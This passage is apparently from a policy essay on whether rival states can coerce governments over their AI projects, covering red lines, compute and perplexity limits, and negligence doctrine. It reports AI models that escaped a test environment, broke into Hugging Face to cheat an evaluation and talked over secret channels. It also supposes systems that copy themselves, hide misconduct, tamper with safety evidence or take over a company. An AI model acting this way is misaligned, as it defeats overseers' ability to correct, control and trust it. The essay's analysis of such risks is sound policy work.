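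*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots or terrorism. In each period, the government chooses whether to intervene by force. If it does not, the local authority decides, unobserved by the government, whether to make a burdensome effort at prevention. Chance then determines how large a disturbance follows. Effort makes large disturbances less likely but cannot rule them out, so when one happens, the government cannot tell whether the local authority was negligent or unlucky.

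In this model, the coercing state's best policy includes repeated and costly interventions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careless host suffers a major attack in 40 percent of years and a careful one in 10 percent, and that the coercing state answers every attack with a punishment that does the host 100 units of harm. Being careful spares the host an average of 30 units a year, so it will take care if the burden of doing so is less than that. But the coercing state still has to punish the careful host one year in ten, because if it excused bad luck, every host would claim bad luck after an attack.

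Suppose that care lowers a weak host's risk only from 40 percent to 38. Being careful then reduces its expected punishment by just 2 a year, and it is punished almost as often as a host that makes no effort. The reasoning that justifies punishing a capable but unlucky host does not apply to one whose efforts barely reduce the risk, though the two may look the same from abroad.

Padró i Miquel and Yared also find that as it becomes harder for the local authority to exert effort, the best policy is to intervene more often and more harshly, though for a shorter time. A state might therefore act rationally in punishing a struggling host severely, provided it believed that the host's effort still made a difference. Halutz's reported answer suggests that he had not considered that question. Strategic culture seems to explain Lebanon in 2006 better than the model does, but the model may explain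 cases in which the coercing state had thought harder about its host.

The model fits an irrecoverable loss of control poorly. In the model, the government's threats of costly punishment are credible only because both sides expect to cooperate again afterwards, and a disaster that ended the relationship would remove that expectation. The model also assumes that the largest disturbances are the clearest signs of negligence. But if nobody understood the AI systems well enough to prevent a very large disaster, a project could cause one even if its staff worked carefully.

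A coercing state has another reason to distrust a government's claim that it is powerless. If it spared every government that made this claim, governments would have less reason to gain control of their AI projects and more reason to hide the control they had. This is a good argument for making the threat early, while a government can still build up that control.

*Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* shows how harsh demands can cause disobedience. The article models a foreign state that bargains with a government whose subjects, such as soldiers, traders or militants, can break the agreement on their own. The more the government concedes, the more its subjects gain by defying it. In the article's numerical example, the subjects comply without enforcement as long as the foreign state takes no more than a quarter of what is at stake. Between a quarter and a half, the government has to enforce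 the agreement. Above a half, enforcement is no longer worthwhile for the government, so it lets them break the agreement.

This is a plausible account of a government trying to restrain a powerful AI company. If the foreign state demanded only a pause in one dangerous training run, the company might obey because it would still have a lot to lose. If the foreign state demanded an end to the whole business, the managers would have more reason to carry on secretly or move abroad, and the government might lack the resources to stop them. The model is less useful for AI systems that have escaped the company's control, because it assumes that a large enough penalty would make the government's subjects comply.

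When enforcement costs too much and the violations are serious, the foreign state in the model goes to war and solves the problem itself. The article's historical example is the American expedition into Mexico. In March 1916 the rebel leader Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico. Venustiano Carranza's government, which was fighting more than one rebellion with an unreliable army, could not prevent such attacks. The United States stopped relying on a government it thought incapable and sent its own troops after Villa. Within days they were scattering his forces, though they never caught him. President Woodrow Wilson decided to withdraw them in January 1917, after the raids had stopped and Carranza's troops had shown that they could fight Villa's men near the border.

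However, attacking a host to make it crack down on a group can also weaken its ability to do so, a problem David Carter calls the "compellence dilemma". Bombing that damages a government's police or communications gives the government more reason to comply but also lowers *k*. An attack on the host of an AI project could have the same effect if it disrupted the laboratory's monitoring or scattered the engineers who understood the systems.

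Carter, in *A blessing or a curse?*, also found from data on terrorist groups that state support helps a group sustain itself, but that the country under attack is more likely to eliminate the group by force if the sponsor shelters it on its own territory. The finding concerns force used against the group, so it doesn't support threatening the host. It does suggest that a coercing state is not necessarily helpless if its threat fails.

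### Whether anyone could deter the AI systems themselves

If the host government cannot control the AI systems, other states might try to threaten the systems directly. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that this would work. Deterrence requires the capacity to hurt, which nuclear weapons gave states by exposing every country's cities and people to attack. An AI system that pursued aims its makers did not intend would have no territory, population or industry to threaten, no voters to answer to, and no worries about who would succeed it in office.

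Gunitsky argues that threatening to switch off an AI system works only if the system expects the punishment and values its continued existence. He gives the example of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Some of them apparently did not expect to be punished. He also questions whether a system has a survival instinct if someone can instantly copy its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to another server, or if it is a minor sub-agent created for a mindless task.

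His second condition may be stricter than it needs to be. A system that did not value its own survival could still try to avoid being switched off, because it could not finish its task afterwards. The threat could then influence the system, although the effect would be hard to predict. The system might obey, but it might also hide its misconduct or make copies of itself. If it expected a copy to complete the task, losing the original would hardly matter to it.

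A threat to switch off an AI system unless it behaves works only if the system believes that good behaviour will keep it running. That promise would also be hard to believe, because engineers who discover that a system has harmful aims will probably want to retrain it or shut it down even if it behaves from then on. A system that understood this would have little reason to confess or surrender.

If a loss of control is irrecoverable, the threat of shutdown is empty by definition because nobody can carry it out. If people can still switch the system off, doing so is usually better than bargaining with it. The threat is most useful between these cases, when engineers have an off-switch but cannot tell which of their many systems are misbehaving. A system might then behave well because it expects someone to catch it if it misbehaves.

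Gunitsky finds a closer comparison in how civilian governments relate to their armies. An army needs enough power to defend the state, and that power would also let it overthrow the government. McMahon and Slantchev note that political scientists regard this "guardianship dilemma" as fundamental to relations between governments and armies. Drawing on Peter Feaver's book *Armed Servants*, Gunitsky describes obedience as a calculation in which soldiers obey when they expect the government to detect and punish disobedience.

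Autocrats who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty instead of competence, divide the chain of command and obstruct communication between units. As a result, their armies fight less well. Gunitsky sees the same trade-off in AI safety measures such as sandboxes (sealed environments for testing AI systems), which reduce the danger by limiting what a system can do.

The comparison helps explain how a host government might lose control. A ruler who faces a dangerous neighbour wants a capable army and may relax the precautions that keep it obedient. Likewise, a government that expects rivals to overtake or sabotage its AI project might give its systems more freedom so they work faster. A foreign threat could then weaken the control that the government would need to comply with it.

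The comparison with an army gives less reason to think that a government could control an AI by punishing disobedience. Officers have careers, families and pensions to lose, so a government can reward or frighten them as individuals. Dividing an army to control it also works only while its units cannot coordinate, and Gunitsky reports that the OpenAI models communicated through secret channels.

AI systems might have more to lose as they gained power. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that a group of rogue agents could take control of an AI company's operations and the development of its future systems. Such agents would hold datacentres and money, and could expect to shape their successors. Steckler thinks it unlikely that AI could then overthrow governments by military force. But even without an army, agents in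 control of a company would have something an enemy could threaten, which would make deterring them conceivable. They would also be better able to protect it, which would make deterrence harder to carry out.

### How far the comparison with armed groups holds

The countries most likely to host advanced AI projects are the United States and China, whose governments are much stronger than Lebanon's. By Pearlman and Atzili's reasoning, that makes them better targets for triadic coercion. Either government could send officials into a laboratory, arrest its managers or cut off its electricity. If the danger came from a company that was ignoring its government, a threat would have a reasonable chance of getting that government to act, judging by the history of triadic coercion.

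Strong hosts can also retaliate, which Israel had little reason to fear the Lebanese state would do. A coercing state can therefore punish weak governments at little risk, but they may be unable to comply, and the governments that could comply are the most dangerous to threaten.

Authority over people does not guarantee control over software. The qualities that Pearlman and Atzili look for in a host would help a government recognise the danger and overrule a company that objected, but they would not enable its engineers to find every copy of a system or predict how it would respond to an attempted shutdown. A government could be strong by every measure in their theory and still have a *k* close to zero. It might not realise this until it tried to stop the system, because companies had always obeyed its orders before.

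The analogy is also weak because fully automated AI research might leave a host government far less time to develop the expertise it lacked. Bhutan took about four years, from 1999 to 2003, to move from Indian pressure to a successful operation, and Nasser strengthened his regime through sweeping reforms.

Armed groups are also easier to negotiate with than AI systems. Berri could offer neutrality in return for his movement's safety because he had followers to protect and could expect them to respect a bargain. Governments can offer militants money, amnesty or a share of power. It is unclear what anyone could offer an AI system with unintended aims, or who could promise that its copies would keep a bargain. But AI systems depend on electricity and specialised machines, which a government can find more easily than fighters hiding among civilians. This gives a strong host government a means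 of control that Lebanon's government never had over Hezbollah, as long as the systems have not spread beyond its reach.

The historical record supports the pessimistic view most strongly when the AI systems have escaped their operators, and supports a more hopeful view when a capable government has merely failed to supervise a laboratory. The record consists mainly of one country's dealings with its neighbours, so it cannot provide a success rate for either situation. The South Asian Voices review also includes control of territory among its measures of a strong regime. This comes close to assuming the result, since a government that controls its territory already has some control over the groups on it.

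### What a threat could still do after control is lost

Punishing a government that has lost control might still deter other governments that have not. One of Israel's stated goals in 2006 was to strengthen deterrence against "the entire region" as well as Hezbollah. Padró i Miquel and Yared cite the historian Edward Luttwak's description of the Ottoman Empire, where an occasional massacre served as a warning for decades. A state that sees its rivals punish the host of a runaway AI project could decide not to start an AI project of its own.

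The disaster might be warning enough, however. Punishment would do more to deter governments that blamed the host's incompetence and believed they could do better. If rivals punished the host for starting a reckless project, other governments would have a reason not to start one. But if rivals punished the host only after it had admitted losing control, those governments might conclude that it was safer to keep such a failure secret.

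A third state might also be able to shut down any copies running on servers in its territory, even if the original host state could not. A threat against that third state could then work in the ordinary way, although a request might be enough if its government was equally alarmed.

The original host would also keep some choices. It could tell other countries what the systems could do and where they were running, let foreign engineers in, and decide not to retaliate if another state attacked the datacentres. Threats could affect all these decisions because the government would still control them. But a government already being punished for something it cannot stop may be unwilling to cooperate. Gunitsky recalls an argument by his late student Nathan Sears that treating dangers to human survival as matters of national security can make them worse. Rivals that wanted the host's help would have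 to ask for specific actions it could still take, and refrain from punishing it if it took them, even while the AI systems were still running.

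## The view that threats should attach to earlier, visible conditions

On this view, rivals should threaten to punish conduct a government controls, rather than a disaster it may be unable to prevent. A government that can no longer stop its AI systems may still be able to open its datacentres to foreign inspectors. Before it lost control, it could also have forbidden its laboratory to hand all the research over to machines. Drunk-driving laws work the same way. A driver who has had six drinks may be unable to avoid a crash, but he could have taken a taxi, and the police can fine him without waiting for an accident.

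The conduct that a threat targets must involve a precursor condition, which is an observable condition that comes before a loss of control and that a government can still change. One example is a datacentre closed to inspectors. A rival that demands entry is asking for a specific action, but a government told to make its AI safe may not know how.

### What changes when the threat attaches to conduct

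Suppose rivals will punish any government they believe has crossed a line, whether or not a disaster follows. Let *q* now be the chance that they detect and punish a real crossing, and *f* the chance that they mistakenly punish a government that held back. (In the earlier calculation, *q* meant the chance of punishment without a disaster, which is closer to *f* here.) As before, *c* is what the government gives up by holding back, *k* is how much holding back lowers the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss in a disaster and *D* is the punishment.

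If the chance of disaster is *p*, a government that crosses the line expects to lose p × L to the disaster and q × D to punishment. A government that holds back loses c, plus (p − k) × L for the danger that remains and f × D for mistaken punishment. Holding back is cheaper when

(q − f) × D + k × L > c

The punishment is no longer multiplied by *k*, so its effect depends on how well rivals can tell whether a government crossed the line, not on whether that government can prevent the disaster.

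With the earlier values of D = 50, L = 100 and c = 30, and with k at 0.25, a threat works if the left side is above 30. If rivals detect 80 percent of crossings and raise false alarms 10 percent of the time, the left side is 60 and the government holds back. If they detect only 35 percent and raise false alarms 30 percent of the time, it is 27.5 and the government goes ahead. The table compares both cases with a threat to punish the disaster itself.

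| k | Punishing the disaster | Punishing conduct, good detection | Punishing conduct, poor detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 60 | 27.5 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 37 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 2.5 |

When k is 0.25, poor detection makes the threat against conduct weaker than the threat against the disaster, because the calculation assumes that rivals would always notice a disaster. Rivals that can see little of a laboratory's work might therefore do better to threaten punishment for the disaster, as long as the government can still prevent it.

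At k = 0.02 the government has almost no control over whether the disaster happens, and a threat to punish the disaster is worth only 3. A threat against conduct is still worth 37 if detection is good. It would do little to prevent the disaster, but it could persuade the government to admit inspectors or reveal where copies of a system were running. The government might also lose far less than 30 by cooperating in these ways. If it lost 5 by admitting inspectors, the threat would work even at k = 0, provided that *q* exceeded *f* by a little more than 0.1.

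If *f* is as high as *q*, no punishment is large enough to help, because the government expects the same treatment whatever it does. A vague line raises *f*, and so does a rival looking for an excuse to attack. When *q* is only slightly higher than *f*, harsher punishment can make up for poor detection, but it also increases what an innocent government expects to lose to false alarms. In the poor-detection case with k = 0.25, *D* would have to exceed 100. An innocent government would then expect to lose more than 30 to false alarms, which is more than it gave up by holding back.

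### Lines that a government could be told not to cross

In its critique of MAIM, MIRI sets three tests for a red line: a state must be unable to reach the unwanted outcome without crossing it, and rivals must be able to monitor it and explain clearly where it is. MIRI considers the lack of such lines the major problem with MAIM. If a government may have lost control of its AI project, the line must also concern something that the government can change.

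Hendrycks and colleagues would draw a line at fully automated AI research. MIRI quotes Hendrycks describing thousands of AI systems doing research by themselves, probably for months. He thinks rivals could notice and disrupt this. From outside, however, a datacentre full of automated researchers may look much like one serving ordinary customers. A rival could tell the difference by learning who chooses the experiments and who checks the results, but it would need spies, defectors or inspectors to do so. The government could order the laboratory to keep people in charge. This would be easiest before the automated research began, because the laboratory would not yet have a faster method to give up.

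This line may also fail MIRI's test that the outcome must be impossible to reach without crossing the line. In May 2026, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the case that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had made about the risks of automated research. METR found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A laboratory's work could then move too fast for its supervisors to keep up, even while a few people still directed it.

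Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said in their Beijing statement of March 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a similar position in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

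A government can require by law that a person approve changes, and a laboratory would break that rule before it had automated everything. But approval can become a formality, because an engineer who signs off on a thousand changes a day satisfies the rule without understanding what the systems are doing. A foreign government also cannot see whether anyone has signed off.

Inspectors could learn more from good records. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems. With access to such logs, inspectors could check who had approved a change and how long they had spent on it. But Anthropic warns that AI systems this capable might tamper with evidence about their own safety, so inspectors would need records that the systems could not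 alter.

Rivals could also object to a laboratory using powerful systems internally before outsiders have evaluated them. The Dialogues' Shanghai statement of July 2025 asked developers to obtain outside evaluations before deploying powerful models. A rule that covered only public release would miss much of the danger. Anthropic expects sabotage by AI systems to be most relevant in the near term inside AI companies, where the systems could influence how their successors are trained and how people judge their safety. The company recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

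A rival can check this condition fairly easily if it helps choose the evaluators, because it will know whether the laboratory let them in. The government can require their admission without giving up much. A waiting period would give the evaluators time to work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Fourteen days is short for a thorough evaluation, and evaluators who are admitted may still not see what they need.

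Computing power is easier to observe than research because it requires buildings, electricity and specialised chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. The chips that AI runs on can be counted, which is a good reason to base the threshold for a threat on them.

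MIRI favours drawing lines at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. In November 2025, its researchers turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Outside analysts believe OpenAI used more than ten times that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A government could comply with the monitoring by registering its chips, gathering them in known places and admitting inspectors. Accepting the training limit would be a much greater sacrifice, because it would mean no longer building models of a kind that companies already sell.

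A limit on computing power can also become outdated. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI publication, argue that threats of sabotage are stable only if states can see one another's projects well. They think visibility is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they say this could change. If better algorithms let a laboratory do the same work with a few hundred, rivals might count every large datacentre correctly and still miss the dangerous project.

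The last candidate condition is the hardening of datacentres, which Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals may treat as an escalation. A government can easily choose not to bury a datacentre or place air defences around it. Rivals can see either measure by satellite, though they cannot see how well the laboratory protects its software. Hardening is also weak evidence that anyone is losing control. It is mainly a sign that rivals may soon be unable to disable the project by force.

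Forbidding strong protection would conflict with other safety measures. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends defences strong enough to stop even leading states from stealing a model. According to Barnett and Scher, mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project. No laboratory could be confident of striking this balance, because stolen tools and methods may give a criminal group some of a state's abilities. Anthropic suggests that a credible common safety regime could ease the conflict. Developers bound by it would not need to treat one another as threats to their models, so they could let one another's inspectors in while keeping everyone else out.

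### A company reaches its own line

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold close to the one Hendrycks and colleagues want. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Dramatic acceleration means that the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. If computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, they would instead bring two years' worth, an 81-fold improvement, in one.

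In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

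METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

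METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. The cause matters because Anthropic's line concerns automation, and progress can speed up for other reasons. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces faster progress on public benchmarks to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

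A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally:

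rate of new ideas = √labour × √computing power for experiments

With computing power fixed, doubling the rate of new ideas takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. She stresses that her figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, AI was already supplying most of the effective research labour at a company where people still directed the work, and a line set at full automation would not yet have been crossed.

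METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then said in an amended filing on 10 November 2026 that it had done so. It based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

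A foreign government would have had great difficulty enforcing this line. Specialists with unusual access produced estimates both above and below two, and Anthropic changed its public position within about three months. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could have helped competitors, so a rival could read the conclusion but not check it. Including expected progress is useful to a company that wants an early warning, but outsiders cannot observe what a company expects. Anthropic would also have had more to lose by announcing that it had crossed the line if another country had promised to attack its datacentres in response.

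Crossing the line also does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to halt training at a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A government threat that applied to every laboratory might weaken that excuse, because a company that stopped would no longer expect its competitors to continue. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

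### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a simpler measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported his call for common limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word or fragment of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Researchers average the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the text that actually followed. This average is the model's loss, and

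perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to one in four, the model's perplexity would fall to 4. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say what the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that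 ignored it. Without a checker or a penalty, *q* and *D* would both be close to zero, so compliance would depend on goodwill.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a laboratory trained a better model on the same chips, it would stay within a limit on computing power, but the new model would have lower perplexity.

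Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive feedback. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

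Kaplan also thinks that laboratories could cheat very easily, by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Honest laboratories might respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce systems that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

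Cheating would be a greater problem for threats between governments than for an agreement among companies that broadly trust one another. Inspectors could test a model on text the laboratory had never seen, but they would still need to know that it was the laboratory's best model and that nobody had trained it to score badly. Kaplan's extra measures are closer to what rivals fear but harder to check. METR needed eleven weeks inside one cooperative company to estimate how much AI was speeding up that company's research.

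### How early to draw the line

Red lines that rivals can easily see tend to come early in AI development, so they also forbid much harmless work. A limit on chips would affect medical researchers as well as anyone trying to automate AI research, and MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits. Few governments would believe a threat of war over an unregistered datacentre. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike to enforce an international agreement. A single state making the same threat without such an agreement would have much less support.

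Defenders of early lines can answer that small demands need only small threats. Suppose the most a rival could credibly threaten is a trade penalty worth 10 to the host government. With good detection, the threat adds 7 to the left side of the condition. That is enough to obtain chip registration if registration costs the government 5, even if registration does nothing to lower the chance of disaster, but not enough to make the government give up advanced AI at a cost of 30. Early threats are therefore better for obtaining information than for stopping research, and the information would improve *q* for later, more serious threats.

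Threatening a country's other assets to make it accept inspections would be unprecedented, according to MIRI, and states would have reason to resist such blackmail. They would have less reason to resist if the threatening state accepted the same inspections. Reciprocity would also lower *c*, because the host government would learn as much about its rivals as they learned about it.

Lines drawn late allow more useful work and might justify harsher threats, but a laboratory may reach them before anyone agrees how to respond. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep research from accelerating further over the next year. If rivals needed six months to confirm a crossing and choose a response, they would have to draw the line at least six months before the point of danger. If research doubled its normal pace, it would make a year's progress in those six months, so a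 line chosen using the old pace would come too late.

Once a laboratory has crossed a line, rivals have to make it reverse course, which is compellence and is harder than deterrence. They can partly avoid this problem by attaching threats to decisions that recur, such as whether to start a new training run or use a new model internally. A government that let one model go unevaluated can still be deterred from doing the same with the next, without having to undo anything in public. If the threat is attached to fully automated research, rivals get no second chance to deter, because the research continues until someone stops it. Recurring conditions also lose their value once AI systems can start the next training run without human approval.

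A government that respects every line may still lose control of its AI project. Rivals would have to keep their promise not to punish it, even after a disaster, or the next government would see no reason to comply. They would also have to decide how to treat a government whose laboratory crossed a line in secret. That decision would depend partly on whether the government had the legal power to discover and prevent the violation.

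## The view that governments should answer for their AI laboratories

On this view, a government is responsible when its laboratory secretly crosses a red line, even if it lacked the power to inspect the laboratory or order a halt, because it could have given itself that power earlier. Rivals should therefore use their threats to change how the government oversees the laboratory, pressing for inspectors, laws and a rehearsed way to shut a project down while the AI systems still obey the people running them.

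Such powers could make the threat from the first calculation work. That threat failed because the government saw only even odds that its laboratory would obey a shutdown order. If a shutdown law and officials on site raise those odds to nine in ten, *k* rises from 0.125 to 0.225. The left side of the condition is then 33.75, which is more than the 30 the government would lose by stopping, so the same threat works. The new powers do not help if the laboratory cannot stop its own systems.

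### Nuclear material that leaks

After the attacks of September 2001, American strategists worried that terrorists might obtain a nuclear weapon from a state. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) distinguishes two ways this could happen: transfer, in which a government sells or hands over a weapon, and leakage, in which thieves steal a weapon or the uranium or plutonium for one. A threat can address a government's decision to sell, but a theft may result from years of spending too little on guards and locks, without the government having made any decision to let it happen.

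Corr (2005), in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, argued that the United States should threaten states over leakage too. Under his negligence doctrine, it would retaliate against a state that had failed to secure its nuclear material if terrorists used that material in an attack. The terrorists may be dead or impossible to find, but the careless state can be found. Corr cited an American legal rule called negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a gun or a car to a person he knows is incompetent is liable for the resulting harm. The rule arguably fits AI better than uranium because it concerns things handed over willingly. A thief takes uranium against its owner's will, whereas a government can knowingly let a laboratory hand its research to systems nobody understands.

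At about the same time, Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, supported expanding deterrence to negligent states. Elbridge Colby, later the Pentagon's head of policy, developed the idea in a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution. Colby wanted the people able to prevent a catastrophic attack, rather than its likely victims, to fear it most. He proposed retaliating, though not necessarily with violence, against anyone whose gross negligence had made an attack possible.

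Colby also argued that punishing an attack takes less intelligence work than preventing one, because investigators already know what happened and have time to be thorough. This holds for a recoverable loss of control, but after an irrecoverable one, investigators might not have that time. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that the hard part of tracing nuclear terrorism would be connecting the attack to a group, since connecting the group to a sponsor state would be fairly simple. Similarly, an investigator who knows which company's AI system broke into a network would usually know which government to blame.

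American policy moved some way towards Corr's doctrine. *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi, 2008) traces the change from President George W. Bush's warning to North Korea in 2006 to a speech by his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, in February 2008. Hadley said that the United States would hold any state "fully accountable" for "supporting or enabling" terrorists who sought weapons of mass destruction. A state can enable a theft by accident, so the wording seemed to cover negligence. Litwak considers the phrase deliberately ambiguous because it does not commit the United States to retaliating. He thinks fear of punishment could still lead governments to guard their material better.

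### Why a punished government may hide its loss

Levi opposed extending the threat of retaliation to lax security. Russian and Pakistani leaders already had reason to fear a terrorist bomb in Moscow or Islamabad, and a threat of American retaliation for a bomb in Washington would add little to that fear. It was also not believable that the United States would attack Russia over a theft. The threat would also discourage both governments from letting foreign experts into their nuclear sites, because anything the experts learned could later help trace stolen material to its source.

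His main objection concerns the hours after a theft. Other countries would badly want the government to raise the alarm so that they could join the search. But raising the alarm would identify it as the source if the terrorists succeeded, and its only hope of escaping punishment would be to keep quiet.

A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Assume that an attack follows whether or not the government reports the theft. If it keeps quiet, others trace the material to it with probability *t* and impose the punishment *D*. If it reports the theft, it gets foreign help that is worth *H* to it but faces *D* for certain. It will report only if

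H > (1 − t) × D

With D at 50 and t at 0.3, the help must be worth more than 35. If rivals promise not to punish a government that reports, any help is reason enough to report. Levi therefore wanted the United States to rule out retaliation against states that disclosed a theft, and to persuade its allies to do the same. If France kept the option of punishing Russia, an American promise would not be enough to get Russia to disclose a theft.

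Levi made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might sell a weapon deliberately. Inspectors had already gathered much information about North Korean material, so *t* was high. At *t* = 0.9, reporting would be worthwhile if the help were worth more than 5, and the threat would do less to encourage silence. Levi would not have tried to distinguish an authorised sale from a theft, because he thought the United States could almost never establish which had occurred. But he would have limited any retaliation so that the regime still had a reason to help find other missing weapons.

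An obvious fix is to punish governments only for failing to report. Levi judged this too difficult because outsiders could rarely prove that responsible Pakistani officials had known about a leak. Any threat of punishment would also damage the everyday cooperation that prevented thefts. Litwak is less categorical and thinks governments can manage the tension between punishment and cooperation but cannot remove it.

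Levi's objection is stronger for AI in one respect, because both the laboratory's engineers and their government might conceal an escape. If a foreign threat makes the government punish its laboratory for every escape, the engineers have a reason to hide escapes from the government. The government then cannot report those escapes, and it has less control over the laboratory, although the threat was meant to give it more.

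The objection is weaker in two other respects. AI companies keep dated records of what their systems did and when staff noticed, so an investigator with access to those records could establish who knew what far more easily than a spy in Pakistan could. And a government whose AI systems have attacked another country's networks has an urgent reason to speak, because it needs to show that it did not order the attack. Rivals would more readily believe the attack was an accident if the government told them about it before they discovered it themselves.

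Domestic regulators have long dealt with the same problem by rewarding candour. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A state could similarly promise to spare a foreign government that promptly reported an escape, while cutting off chip sales to one whose laboratories had no reporting rules. Levi himself favoured such conditions on trade, suggesting that sales of nuclear technology to Russia and arms to Pakistan should depend on those countries' everyday security. He objected only to retaliation after a loss.

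### The duty to prevent harm from one's own territory

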